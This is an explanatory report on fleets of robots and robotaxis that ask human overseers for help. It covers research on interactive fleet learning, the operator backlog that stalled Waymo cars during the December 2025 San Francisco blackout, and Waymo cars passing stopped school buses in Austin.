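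Hoque and colleagues kept the simulated fleet at 100 robots and varied the number of overseers from 1 to 50. On the walking tasks, fleets with more overseers completed more tasks, but 50 overseers did hardly better than 25. The return was highest with ten, which suggests that the additional overseers mostly gave help the robots didn't need. A single overseer could not keep up, because the robots fell over faster than one person could stand them up. Resets then took up all the overseer's time, presumably leaving little for the corrections that would have prevented the falls. An understaffed fleet could stay in that state for a long time, because sharing corrections can't help until the overseer has time to give some.

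The minimum length of a correction also affected the return. The return fell when the minimum was a single step, because overseers left too early, and when it was 20 steps or more. Hoque and colleagues suggest that robots learn less from long interventions because the overseer takes them into situations they would not have reached by themselves.

### Four real arms

The physical experiment used four robot arms and two people. Each arm had to push a small cube to a target on a wooden board by choosing one of four pushes, and a cube that hit the edge needed a reset. The researchers did the teleoperation themselves over the internet. They ran three trials of each of four methods, with 250 steps per trial.

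C.U.R. again did best, but only by a small margin, for which Hoque and colleagues offer two reasons. It is harder to train a network to predict breakdowns from camera images than from the exact positions and speeds available in a simulation. Human overseers are also less consistent than programs. When two pushes are equally good, a person may pick one at random, and the robot's networks then make different predictions, which raises its uncertainty estimate even though either push would work.

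That query is unnecessary, and more answers may not prevent others like it. If people keep choosing differently, more data will only confirm that both pushes occur. A robot that asks for help whenever its networks disagree needs some way to distinguish situations where it doesn't know what to do from those where several actions would work.

### Assumptions that make sharing easy

The formal setting makes several assumptions that help one robot's correction serve the rest. All the robots have the same state and action spaces, meaning that the same kinds of measurements describe each robot's situation and each robot can make the same movements. All overseers follow the same policy, so it makes no difference who answers. The overseers also understand a robot's situation perfectly and lose no time switching to another robot. A hard reset always takes the same amount of time.

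The robots also act in sync, with no network delay. In the simulations, the policy gets a training update after every step the robots take, so a correction can start to affect the whole fleet almost at once. This is close to the instant common memory that the mentor model's arithmetic required.

Hoque and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations. Some would be much harder to meet outside robotics, for instance where each copy answers to its own user.

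The assumption of perfect awareness matters because people find it hard to watch several robots at once. Swamy and colleagues had worked on this problem earlier, in *Scaled Autonomy* (2019). As Hoque and colleagues describe the method, one person first supervises four robots while a program learns a model of that person's preferences. The program then uses the model to help the same person supervise twelve robots. The person's judgement about where to look thus carries over from the small fleet to the large one. The model reduces the work of watching, but it does not itself reduce how often a robot needs help.

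### Overseers who give different answers

*IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) dropped the assumption that all overseers act alike. Its simplest example is a simulated robot that has to get past an obstacle in a maze by going above or below it. Each route appears in about half of the 100 demonstrations. Ordinary imitation learning fits one action to all the demonstrations, so it averaged "up" and "down", both correct, into no movement. The robot got stuck at the fork and failed in all 100 trials.

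Their alternative is a network that takes a situation and a possible action and outputs a number, called the energy, which is low when the action suits the situation. At the fork, "up" and "down" can both have low energy while "stand still" has high energy. To act, the robot searches for an action with low energy.

This also requires a new measure of uncertainty, because two networks might pick different actions at the fork even though both have learned that either would work. Datta and colleagues therefore train two networks and use the Jeffreys divergence to compare their probability distributions over all possible actions. For two distributions P and Q, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q plus that of Q from P, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. At the fork, both networks would favour "up" and "down", so the divergence is low and the robot doesn't request human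 help. In an unfamiliar place, the networks have no human examples to learn from, so their distributions differ and the divergence is high.

An imitation learner with the energy network but no corrections handled the fork, then failed every trial when a simulated wind pushed it off course. With both the network and corrections, the robot reached the goal in all 100 trials, without help at that point.

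In a harder test, 100 simulated arms stacked cubes under overseers who followed four different expert policies. The new method completed 26.7 tasks on average against 7.0 for the earlier fleet method, with a return on human effort of 7.84 against 2.30. For all three interactive methods tested, the return is one hundredth of the average reward, to the precision reported. This implies that they all used the same amount of human time, as would happen if every overseer was busy throughout, so the new method apparently improved results without reducing human time. In a physical test with four robots and two people, the new method's return was 4.5 times that of the other methods.

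### Learning when to ask

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, a system that learns both how to act and when to call a person. It trains one policy for many tasks over three rounds. In the first round, people watch the robots all the time and step in when they see fit. In the second and third, they watch only when the system predicts trouble.

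To make the prediction, the system first uses a trained network to forecast what the robot's cameras will show over the next few moments. It then compares the forecast with the moments just before people stepped in earlier, which it treats as examples of impending failure. It also measures how far the forecast lies from situations in the existing data. The system thus uses people's past interventions to learn both how to act and when to ask for help.

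By the end, the policy's success rate without help had risen by 13% on 12 groups of simulated tasks and by 45% on 10 real tasks. With help, the system succeeded more than 95% of the time on both simulated and real tasks. Liu and colleagues write that predicted anomalies and human intervention fell over the rounds. Their measure of this, return on human effort, divides the policy's performance by the number of interventions, so it can rise because the robots succeed more often or because they ask for help less. They compare rounds and tasks rather than fleets of different sizes, so their results don't isolate what a robot gains from corrections given to other robots.

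Some of the fall in requests is also built in, because the system relaxes its test for unfamiliar situations as a task needs less intervention. With the paper's constants, the test would flag the most unusual 22% of ordinary situations for a robot under constant human control and about 6% for a robot that runs entirely by itself. (This treats the formula's variable as the share of autonomous operation. The formula as printed uses the share of human control, which would make robots ask more as they improved and contradicts the description.)

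Relaxing the test makes sense if the robot has learned more, but like overconfidence, it can reduce requests without any learning. The paper includes a useful check in which a person watches the robots throughout, and the researchers compare that person's interventions with the moments the system would have flagged. The overlap was 99% on setting up a coffee mug but only 45% on turning off a tap.

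The study also has some evidence that data from one task helps with another. A policy trained on all the tasks beat single-task policies in most of seven comparisons, and in two of the seven the single-task policy never succeeded.

### Fleets with larger models

More recent fleets use vision-language-action policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes ten two-armed robots that restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes with one such policy. The robots send recordings of their work and of human interventions to a central computer, which keeps training the policy and sends out new versions. A new version typically reaches a robot within seconds or tens of seconds, and the robot switches to it between attempts at a task.

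Robots trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 94% to 98% of attempts, depending on the kind of task. Corrections improved the success rate far more than additional demonstrations did. One policy started with a success rate of about 57%. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations raised it to 61%, while adding three hours of running the fleet with corrections instead raised it to 80%.

*SOP* also varied the size of the fleet, so it comes closest of these studies to measuring sharing. One, two or four robots learned to restock groceries, and the researchers recorded how long each fleet took to reach 80% success. The last two columns are calculated from those times, and the final one compares the total with what the same number of robots would need if each learned alone.

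| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Total robot-minutes | Share of the total without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | 100% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 73% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 41% |

Four robots needed 287 robot-minutes in total. They would have needed 174, the same as one robot, if sharing were perfect, and 694 if they had shared nothing, so sharing saved most of the duplicated effort. Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, although *SOP* calls the speed-up near-linear, which would mean close to four times. After three hours, the four-robot fleet had a success rate of 92.5%, compared with 80.5% for the single robot.

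These figures are minutes of robot time, not interventions. All three runs went from the same starting policy to the same success rate, so people may have stepped in about equally often per robot-minute. If so, each robot in the fleet of four needed about 59% fewer interventions to reach that success rate than a robot learning alone. This is a guess based on three runs with at most four robots. Part of the extra robot time may be unrelated to sharing, because all three runs seem to have used the same computing power for training, and four robots may have produced data faster than the computer could learn from it. *SOP* leaves open whether the speed-up would continue in much larger fleets. Its figures for tasks completed per hour exclude the time people spent resetting the workspace.

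*Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of 16 two-armed robots that share a single policy. The policy is trained on both human interventions and the robots' unaided attempts, using reinforcement learning, which rewards success. It averaged a 95% success rate over eight tasks and improved as the fleet gathered experience. Success rates only roughly indicate how often people intervene. A robot that succeeds more often presumably needs less help, but people may step in before a failure or leave a robot to recover by itself.

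*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focused on the human supervisors. Two people supervised twelve robots, whereas two people supervised four arms in the *Fleet-DAgger* experiment. One person only took over robots by remote control, while the other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and reset the workspaces. By watching all twelve robots, the second person could see which failures kept recurring, so the pair could aim their corrections at those. In effect, this person spotted duplicate queries by eye and could deal with a common problem without waiting for every robot to run into it.

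Zhai and colleagues also trained a model to cut up recordings of the robots working alone and keep only the stretches where a robot made progress or recovered from a mistake. With the same budget of human corrections, adding these stretches improved success rates 1.5 to 3 times as much as using corrections alone. The final policies succeeded 80% to 95% of the time across four tasks. Because the amount of human help was fixed, the comparison measures how much a fleet can learn from each correction, not whether the robots asked for fewer corrections.

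### Learning without new corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports on the largest of these fleets, with up to 96 robots. The robots first learned from demonstrations and human interventions. After that, instead of correcting the robots, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the workspace.

When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of its recording, ending about a third of a second before the attempt stopped. It then searches recordings of successful attempts by any robot in the fleet for the stretches most similar in camera view and joint position. The policy the robots share is then trained more heavily on the best matches, typically ten. For example, if robot 12 fails to put a phone in its box, the policy may be trained more on a recording of robot 57 doing that step successfully.

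This search resembles the mentor model's search for the nearest stored answer, but a bad match does less harm. It mostly wastes training effort, because the policy only learns to repeat a successful action in the situation where it originally worked.

On a multi-stage phone-packing task, learning with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. The trials used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to new robots. When each robot collected data for the same length of time, larger fleets generally ended up with better policies, so each robot benefited from data the others collected.

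The number of new corrections per robot fell to zero because the method uses none. People still had to label the attempts, and each label applies to only one attempt. If an attempt took three minutes, 96 robots would produce 1,920 of them an hour. If each attempt then took ten seconds to label and reset, the work would occupy more than five people, and a fleet twice the size would need twice as many. *SOP* suggests training models to judge success, so that people would label a limited number of attempts and the robots would share the answers.

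## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The simulated robots in these studies mostly got into trouble at different times, so a few overseers could move from one to the next. In the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis had the same problem on the same afternoon. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars sent requests to remote operators faster than the operators could answer, and some stood still at junctions while they waited.

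This closely resembles one overseer answering many copies of an agent. The cars share their driving software and ask a person when unsure, and they wait for the reply to the type of question that caused the trouble. However, the remote operators only give advice, and a car can reject advice that looks unsafe.

### A rule that still needed confirming

Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat traffic lights without power as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns. But a car may still request a confirmation check, in which it asks a remote operator to verify that its plan to go ahead is safe and appropriate, according to Waymo's blog post about the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) adds that the cars wait until an operator has dealt with the request.

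Before a car can apply the rule for dark signals, it has to establish that the signal is dark and not, say, hidden behind a lorry. It then has to decide when to go, among drivers who may not be taking turns. A confirmation check therefore covers both whether the signal has lost power and whether the way is clear. Every car at the junction can use the same answer about the signal, and during a blackout that answer probably holds for most junctions nearby, but each car needs a new answer about whether the way is clear.

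Waymo introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and found that they worked in smaller outages. With a few dozen cars, half a minute of an operator's time per dark signal adds little work. Waymo doesn't say how often operators told a car not to go. If they very rarely did, most of the checks were unnecessary.

Cars do not have to wait for an operator's reply like this. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote operators work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck that gets no answer makes itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo wrote, in a letter published with Aurora's, that its cars may send a request even when they can confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of their requests before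 an operator replies. Confirmation checks at dark signals seem to have been an exception.

Under the industry's standard levels of automation, a level 4 car can always get itself to safety, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

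### From noon to six o'clock

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. Waymo says in its filing that the first signals failed at around noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 PM, it started bringing some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and operators took longer to reply. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or returning them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

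Waymo doesn't explain why its cars stopped coping after five hours. More signals may have failed, traffic was getting worse and night was falling, all of which could make a junction harder to interpret. The decision to halt the service may not have been entirely Waymo's. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, says that mayor Daniel Lurie had trouble reaching Waymo and then wrote to its co-chief executive demanding a halt.

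Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo at first treated this number as confidential, and in January Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on its silence. Some later accounts give the number of stops as a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but Waymo had 829 cars in the area, which averages about 1.9 stops per car.

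Waymo says that some of the stops happened away from dark signals, because of congestion, erratic drivers or ordinary traffic. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop that long.

Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so few cars needed towing. KQED reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks, and two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves. The 96% figure doesn't measure how long the cars were in the way, because a car that blocked a lane for three minutes counts the same as one that blocked it for 40. At a hearing of a San Francisco Board of Supervisors committee on March 2, 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

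A few of the stops seriously disrupted emergency services. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters going to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. In all, dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls, according to GSMinfo. Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the same overload delayed both help for the stalled cars and the people calling to get them moved.

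### Seventy operators and an unknown number of questions

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote operators were on duty worldwide at any given time as of February 17, 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Waymo employs more than 70 because they work in shifts. The system sends each request only to an operator certified for that type, so not everyone on duty can take every question. The 70 also include a team that handles collisions and talks to the police. These figures date from two months after the blackout, so the number on duty that evening may have been different.

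How often Waymo's cars ask remote operators for help is not publicly known. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their operators step in, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. The published mileage and staffing numbers are consistent with very different rates. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 400 a minute. If each answer takes 30 seconds, one question every 2.8 miles would keep 70 operators fully busy, while one every 28 miles would keep them busy a tenth of the time.

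Waymo's letter to Markey includes two statements about staffing on ordinary days. Waymo says that it tracks requests from its cars by city, time of day and expected mileage to have enough operators. It also says that requests per mile keep falling and that it will adjust staffing accordingly.

### Why the average load misleads

A fleet can look well staffed just before it runs into trouble. In an invented example, 3,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and 70 operators take 30 seconds per answer. That makes 50 questions a minute, which keeps 25 operators busy. If the cars get into difficulty independently, the number of questions will nearly always be between 36 and 64 a minute, while the operators can handle 140. A fleet ten times larger would ask ten times as many questions with only about three times as much random variation, so its workload would be proportionally steadier. A manager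 looking at these numbers might well conclude that there were too many operators.

In a blackout, the cars no longer need help independently of one another. Suppose 800 of them are among dark signals and, for simplicity, the rest of the fleet sends no questions. Each car drives for a while, sends a question and stops until it gets the answer. At 140 answers a minute, each of the 800 cars gets one every 5.7 minutes on average. If a car drives for 4 minutes between questions and the answer takes half a minute, it spends the remaining 1.2 minutes waiting for an operator to become free. If it drives for only 1 minute, it waits 4.2 minutes.

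| Minutes of driving between questions | Questions per minute if no car had to wait | Typical wait for an operator, in minutes | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | almost none | 38 |
| 4 | 178 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 2 | 320 | 3.2 | 520 |
| 1 | 533 | 4.2 | 660 |

Cars hardly wait for an answer as long as they drive for more than about 5.2 minutes between questions. Below that, the wait grows quickly. It eventually levels off because a stopped car sends no new questions, but by then hundreds of cars are standing in the street, in the way of other road users.

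The daily average would show very little of this. If the operators spent one hour at their limit of 140 answers a minute and the other 23 at the usual 50, the average would be 54.

A fall in ordinary questions could make the next blackout worse if it led the owner to employ fewer operators. If the owner halved the staff to 35, the wait with 4 minutes between a car's questions would rise from 1.2 minutes to 6.9. To make up for the lost staff, the cars would also have to get better at handling dark signals.

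The real cars probably asked less often than those in the example. Even if Waymo's cars had made all of their roughly 7,000 crossings within one hour and asked at every one, they would have sent about 117 questions a minute, which 70 operators could have handled at 30 seconds each. So something else must have caused the backlog. The answers may have taken longer than 30 seconds, fewer operators may have been free or certified to give them, or the cars may have asked repeatedly or about other things, such as gridlock. Cars in other cities were also sending requests.

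Shortly after the blackout, Smith speculated that the mobile network might have failed, or that the cars might have rejected all the advice they received. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than the shortage of operators alone would. Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so it mattered which car an operator helped first. If a third of the answers went to cars that couldn't move and had to ask again, 70 operators would do the work of about 47.

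Axios reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks, but in its own account Waymo mentions only the spike in requests and the backlog. Koopman, who has worked on rare driving situations, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### Duplicates sent before an answer can spread

Sharing an answer helps only those cars that have not yet asked. In the example with 4 minutes between questions, if the 800 cars send their first questions evenly over the 4 minutes, 100 of them ask during the 30 seconds an operator takes to finish the first answer, and 99 of those questions are duplicates. With 1 minute between questions, there are 399 duplicates.

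If the answer takes ten minutes to reach every car, the fleet will have sent about 1,600 questions in the first case and 2,000 in the second. If it takes 55 minutes, the time Waymo took to suspend service after requests surged, even the fleet that sends questions more slowly will have sent nearly 8,000.

The first traffic signals failed five hours before the surge, and by about 3 PM Waymo's own buildings had lost power. If Waymo had messaged every car in the area then, the message would have come before most of the duplicate requests. But the operators were keeping up for most of the afternoon, so no one could have told from their workload that such a message was needed.

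An operator's answer could also be shared only among the cars at one junction. According to GSMinfo, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and another seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. If the first of the six had asked whether the signal was out, the answer would have applied to the other five. This would spare operators fewer questions than sharing answers across the city, but an operator would still look at each junction once.

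### Telling the whole fleet about an outage

Waymo told the commission that it had made two changes that directly affect the cars' questions to staff. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and should lead them to ask less. Its blog post describes fleet-wide updates that let the cars cross junctions with dead signals "more decisively".

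The outage notice is a shared answer to the part of the confirmation check that is the same for every car, which is whether the signals are likely to have lost power. Cars get this answer in advance, but each car still has to work out whether the way is clear. Staff can withdraw the notice by unmarking the region when the power returns.

Asking less often could save a great deal of labour. In the invented example, if the cars asked at only one in ten of the dark signals where they asked before, the time between questions would rise from 1 minute to about 10 minutes. The queue would disappear and 38 operators would be enough, whereas the owner would need 267 to eliminate the queue by hiring.

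Waymo told the March hearing that it had also improved its ability to add staff in a major incident and set up a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. Extra operators help with any surge, including one that no prepared notice covers. Having fewer cars on the road also shortens the queue. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, said in its own reply to Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and will make fewer cars available if necessary. In the example, taking half of the 800 cars off the road would eliminate the queue if each car goes 4 minutes between questions, but at 1 minute there would still be a wait of about 1.4 minutes. Waymo also took cars off the road when it suspended its service, although a car stuck in a junction can't leave until someone helps it.

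### Where the outage notice doesn't apply

Waymo says in its blog post that congestion required police to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. The signals there are dark, but the four-way-stop rule doesn't apply because drivers must follow the officer's directions. The outage notice is still true, but a car that relied on it without noticing the officer would wrongly treat the junction as a four-way stop. If police had been directing traffic at 1% of the 7,000 crossings, Waymo's cars would have had to recognise this about 70 times.

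The old confirmation checks gave an operator the chance to spot the officer. Operators make mistakes too, as one did about a stopped school bus, but a notice that removes nine out of ten checks also removes nine out of ten of those chances. The cars should therefore still request a check whenever a person in the road is giving signals, even if this brings back some of the queue.

Later events suggest that this is a weak point. In November 2026, a Waymo car on a San Francisco freeway tried to pass two police cars that were slowing traffic so a maintenance crew could work, according to ynet's *איבדו שליטה*. Police in Austin have complained of Waymo cars entering areas that officers had closed, GSMinfo reports. In both cases the cars seem to have followed the usual rules of the road when a police instruction overrode them, though neither case involved dark signals.

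The notice should also be limited to a specific area and time. A marked region may include junctions that still have power, and power may return street by street during repairs. A car at a working signal should obey the light regardless of the notice. In San Francisco, some areas were still without power the next day when Waymo resumed service elsewhere, so a single citywide notice would have been out of date in most of the city.

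### Evidence since the blackout

Waymo says the alerts and the regional marking are in place, but outsiders have few ways to check how well they work. The obvious test is to compare requests per dark signal before and after the update, but Waymo keeps its request figures secret. In its regular reports to the state, it also redacts where its cars stop away from the kerb and how long stoppages last, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026). Hatlestad volunteers with a climate group that wants fewer cars of any kind. Waymo said it was releasing the 1,593 figure voluntarily and reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

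There is more evidence about other hazards, and it is mostly discouraging. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company sent out a software update but later had to pause service in Atlanta when a car drove into floodwater again. When heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18, Waymo cars made the opposite error, stopping and blocking junctions. It is unclear whether the update caused this.

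An update for road works also fell short. ynet reports that at least 13 Waymo cars entered closed work zones in April and May 2026, seven of them around San Francisco on a single day. It also reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the software. On November 5, three more cars drove into a closed work zone near Burlingame, California. The state then barred Waymo from running driverless cars on its freeways until the company could show that they recognise work zones, closures and emergency vehicles.

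Floods and road works show that a correction sent to every car can miss variants of the problem it was meant to solve. They don't test the update for dark signals, and that update may work well. Waymo has meanwhile become more willing to take its cars off the road in advance. It agreed to pause its San Francisco service on November 23 ahead of a storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). A pause prevents a surge of questions from the cars, but it also leaves riders without the service.

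### The 30-second hotline rule

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, covers the telephone queue. From July 1, 2026, it was due to require companies to run a line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED. The dispatcher in the blackout waited more than 100 times as long. Thirty-one calls in a day are few compared with the requests from the cars, so a small team dedicated to the hotline could probably have answered them promptly. The rule sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, so a company could meet the 30-second deadline by moving operators from the cars to the telephones. That would leave more cars stuck and bring in more calls.

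The law also covers emergency geofences, areas that first responders can tell driverless cars to avoid. The people at the scene send one instruction to all the cars before any of them has requested guidance, which reverses the usual order. A geofence around a junction under police control would deal with the main case in which the outage notice is misleading. At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments recommended connecting their own "avoid the area" notifications to Waymo's software. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, said he couldn't commit to this at the hearing but that the company was willing to discuss it.

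## Waymo and stopped school buses in Austin: one answer, one update

In the blackout, answers reached Waymo's cars too late. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got an answer in time, but the answer was wrong, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. That answer went to only one car, whereas two months earlier Waymo had sent its whole fleet of more than 3,000 cars a software update meant to stop them from passing school buses.

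The January exchange closely matches an overseer answering a copy of an agent. The update is only an analogy, because Waymo's engineers wrote it after finding a fault, not in response to a question from a car.

### The answer on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the event in a preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 AM, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes each way and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. A Waymo car with nobody in it was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to do so. Then:

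1. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
4. The operator, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it.

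There was no crash. Reuters reporter Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car to ask, but the NTSB reports only the order of events.

The NTSB has not explained why the operator said no. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the operator lacked a US driver's licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Both explanations seem unlikely for an operator in Michigan, because the licence problem concerns Waymo's operators in the Philippines, and Waymo puts the median one-way delay from its US centres at about 150 milliseconds.

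The NTSB doesn't mention the answer affecting any other Waymo car, but that doesn't rule it out. Sharing the "No" directly would have made little sense, because a school bus turns its signals on and off at every stop, and the answer was about one bus for a few seconds. The answer could have affected other cars later if Waymo retrained its software on operators' answers, as the robot fleets do with corrections. Waymo says it logs all exchanges and audits them regularly, so it should be able to check. The driver behind the Waymo car may have waited for it and then followed its example, or may have been about to pass the bus anyway.

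### Why the car accepted a wrong answer

According to Markey's office, all seven companies it questioned claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote operator. Waymo wrote that its driving software "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe". Zoox went further, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its software must validate and approve every suggestion. Markey's office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

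Waymo's sentence is still literally true, since the car presumably did not classify the answer as unsafe, but the assurance is much weaker than it sounds. A car can check a suggested route against its own sensors and reject one that leads into a wall. In Austin, the car requested a fact from the operator because it could not determine that fact itself, so it also lacked the information needed to recognise a wrong answer.

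A car may still have reason for doubt. Suppose operators get this question wrong 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. If the car assigned a 50% chance to the signals being active, a "No" should lower that to 2%. If it started at 90%, the chance after a "No" is still about 16%, and if it started at 99%, about 67%. A car that started at 90% should ask a second operator before moving. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 0.4%, provided the second operator's errors are independent of the first's.

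Asking again would add little delay, since Waymo says the average answer takes "a matter of seconds". The NTSB has not published the car's own estimate, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether this rule would have kept the car in place.

### The fault and the update

The earlier passings had a different cause, which Waymo described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. All 3,067 cars in the recall, which covered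 the whole fleet, had this fault.

The first known case was on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta, near children getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month. A safety committee approved a correction on October 30, and Waymo sent it to the cars in stages from November 5 to 17, finishing 56 days after the first known case. With the update, a car should stay put for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, even if it seems to be in the way.

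Waymo filed the recall on December 10, when every car already had the update, so the recall brought no new software. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo seems to have two failed fixes, but he may be counting the November update and the December recall as separate fixes.

Austin ISD's letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), counts 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo assured the district on November 5 that updates were in place. However, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 no later than November 14, three days before the rollout ended. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the five cases don't show that the update failed, because the cars involved may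 not have had it yet.

Later cases are better evidence. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, which makes five more passings in about two months. Excluding holidays, that period had perhaps six school weeks, so the earlier rate of 1.5 passings a week would have produced about nine. The update may have helped, although a drop this large would happen by chance about one time in nine.

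The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 AM and from 3 to 7 PM until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. A halt would have suspended service for more than eight hours a day, but it would have worked whatever the cause of the passings, while an update works only if the engineers have found the cause.

### What the investigators have found since

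In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet reached a conclusion on either.

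Most incidents came after the update, but it may still have had an effect, because the period afterwards was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and the query began almost a year after the update. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next twelve, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 2.5.

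Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, but Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on people catching violations as they happen.

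The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put its end in early 2027. The agency can recommend changes but can't enforce them.

It is therefore still unclear why the update missed the later cases, but several facts suggest more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in the August release, fewer than the 19 passings the district had recorded by then. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some cars did not stop at all, whereas the recall describes cars that slow down or stop and then go. In December, Waymo met with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).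 Some cars may have had trouble recognising active signals.

The January car stayed stopped and asked for help, so it did not repeat the behaviour described in the recall. The update required cars to remain stopped for a school bus with active signals, but the operator told this car that there was no such bus, so it would have gone even if the update worked as designed. A rule sent to a whole fleet works only when each copy, or the person it asks, correctly recognises the situation the rule covers.

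### A thousand mistakes or none

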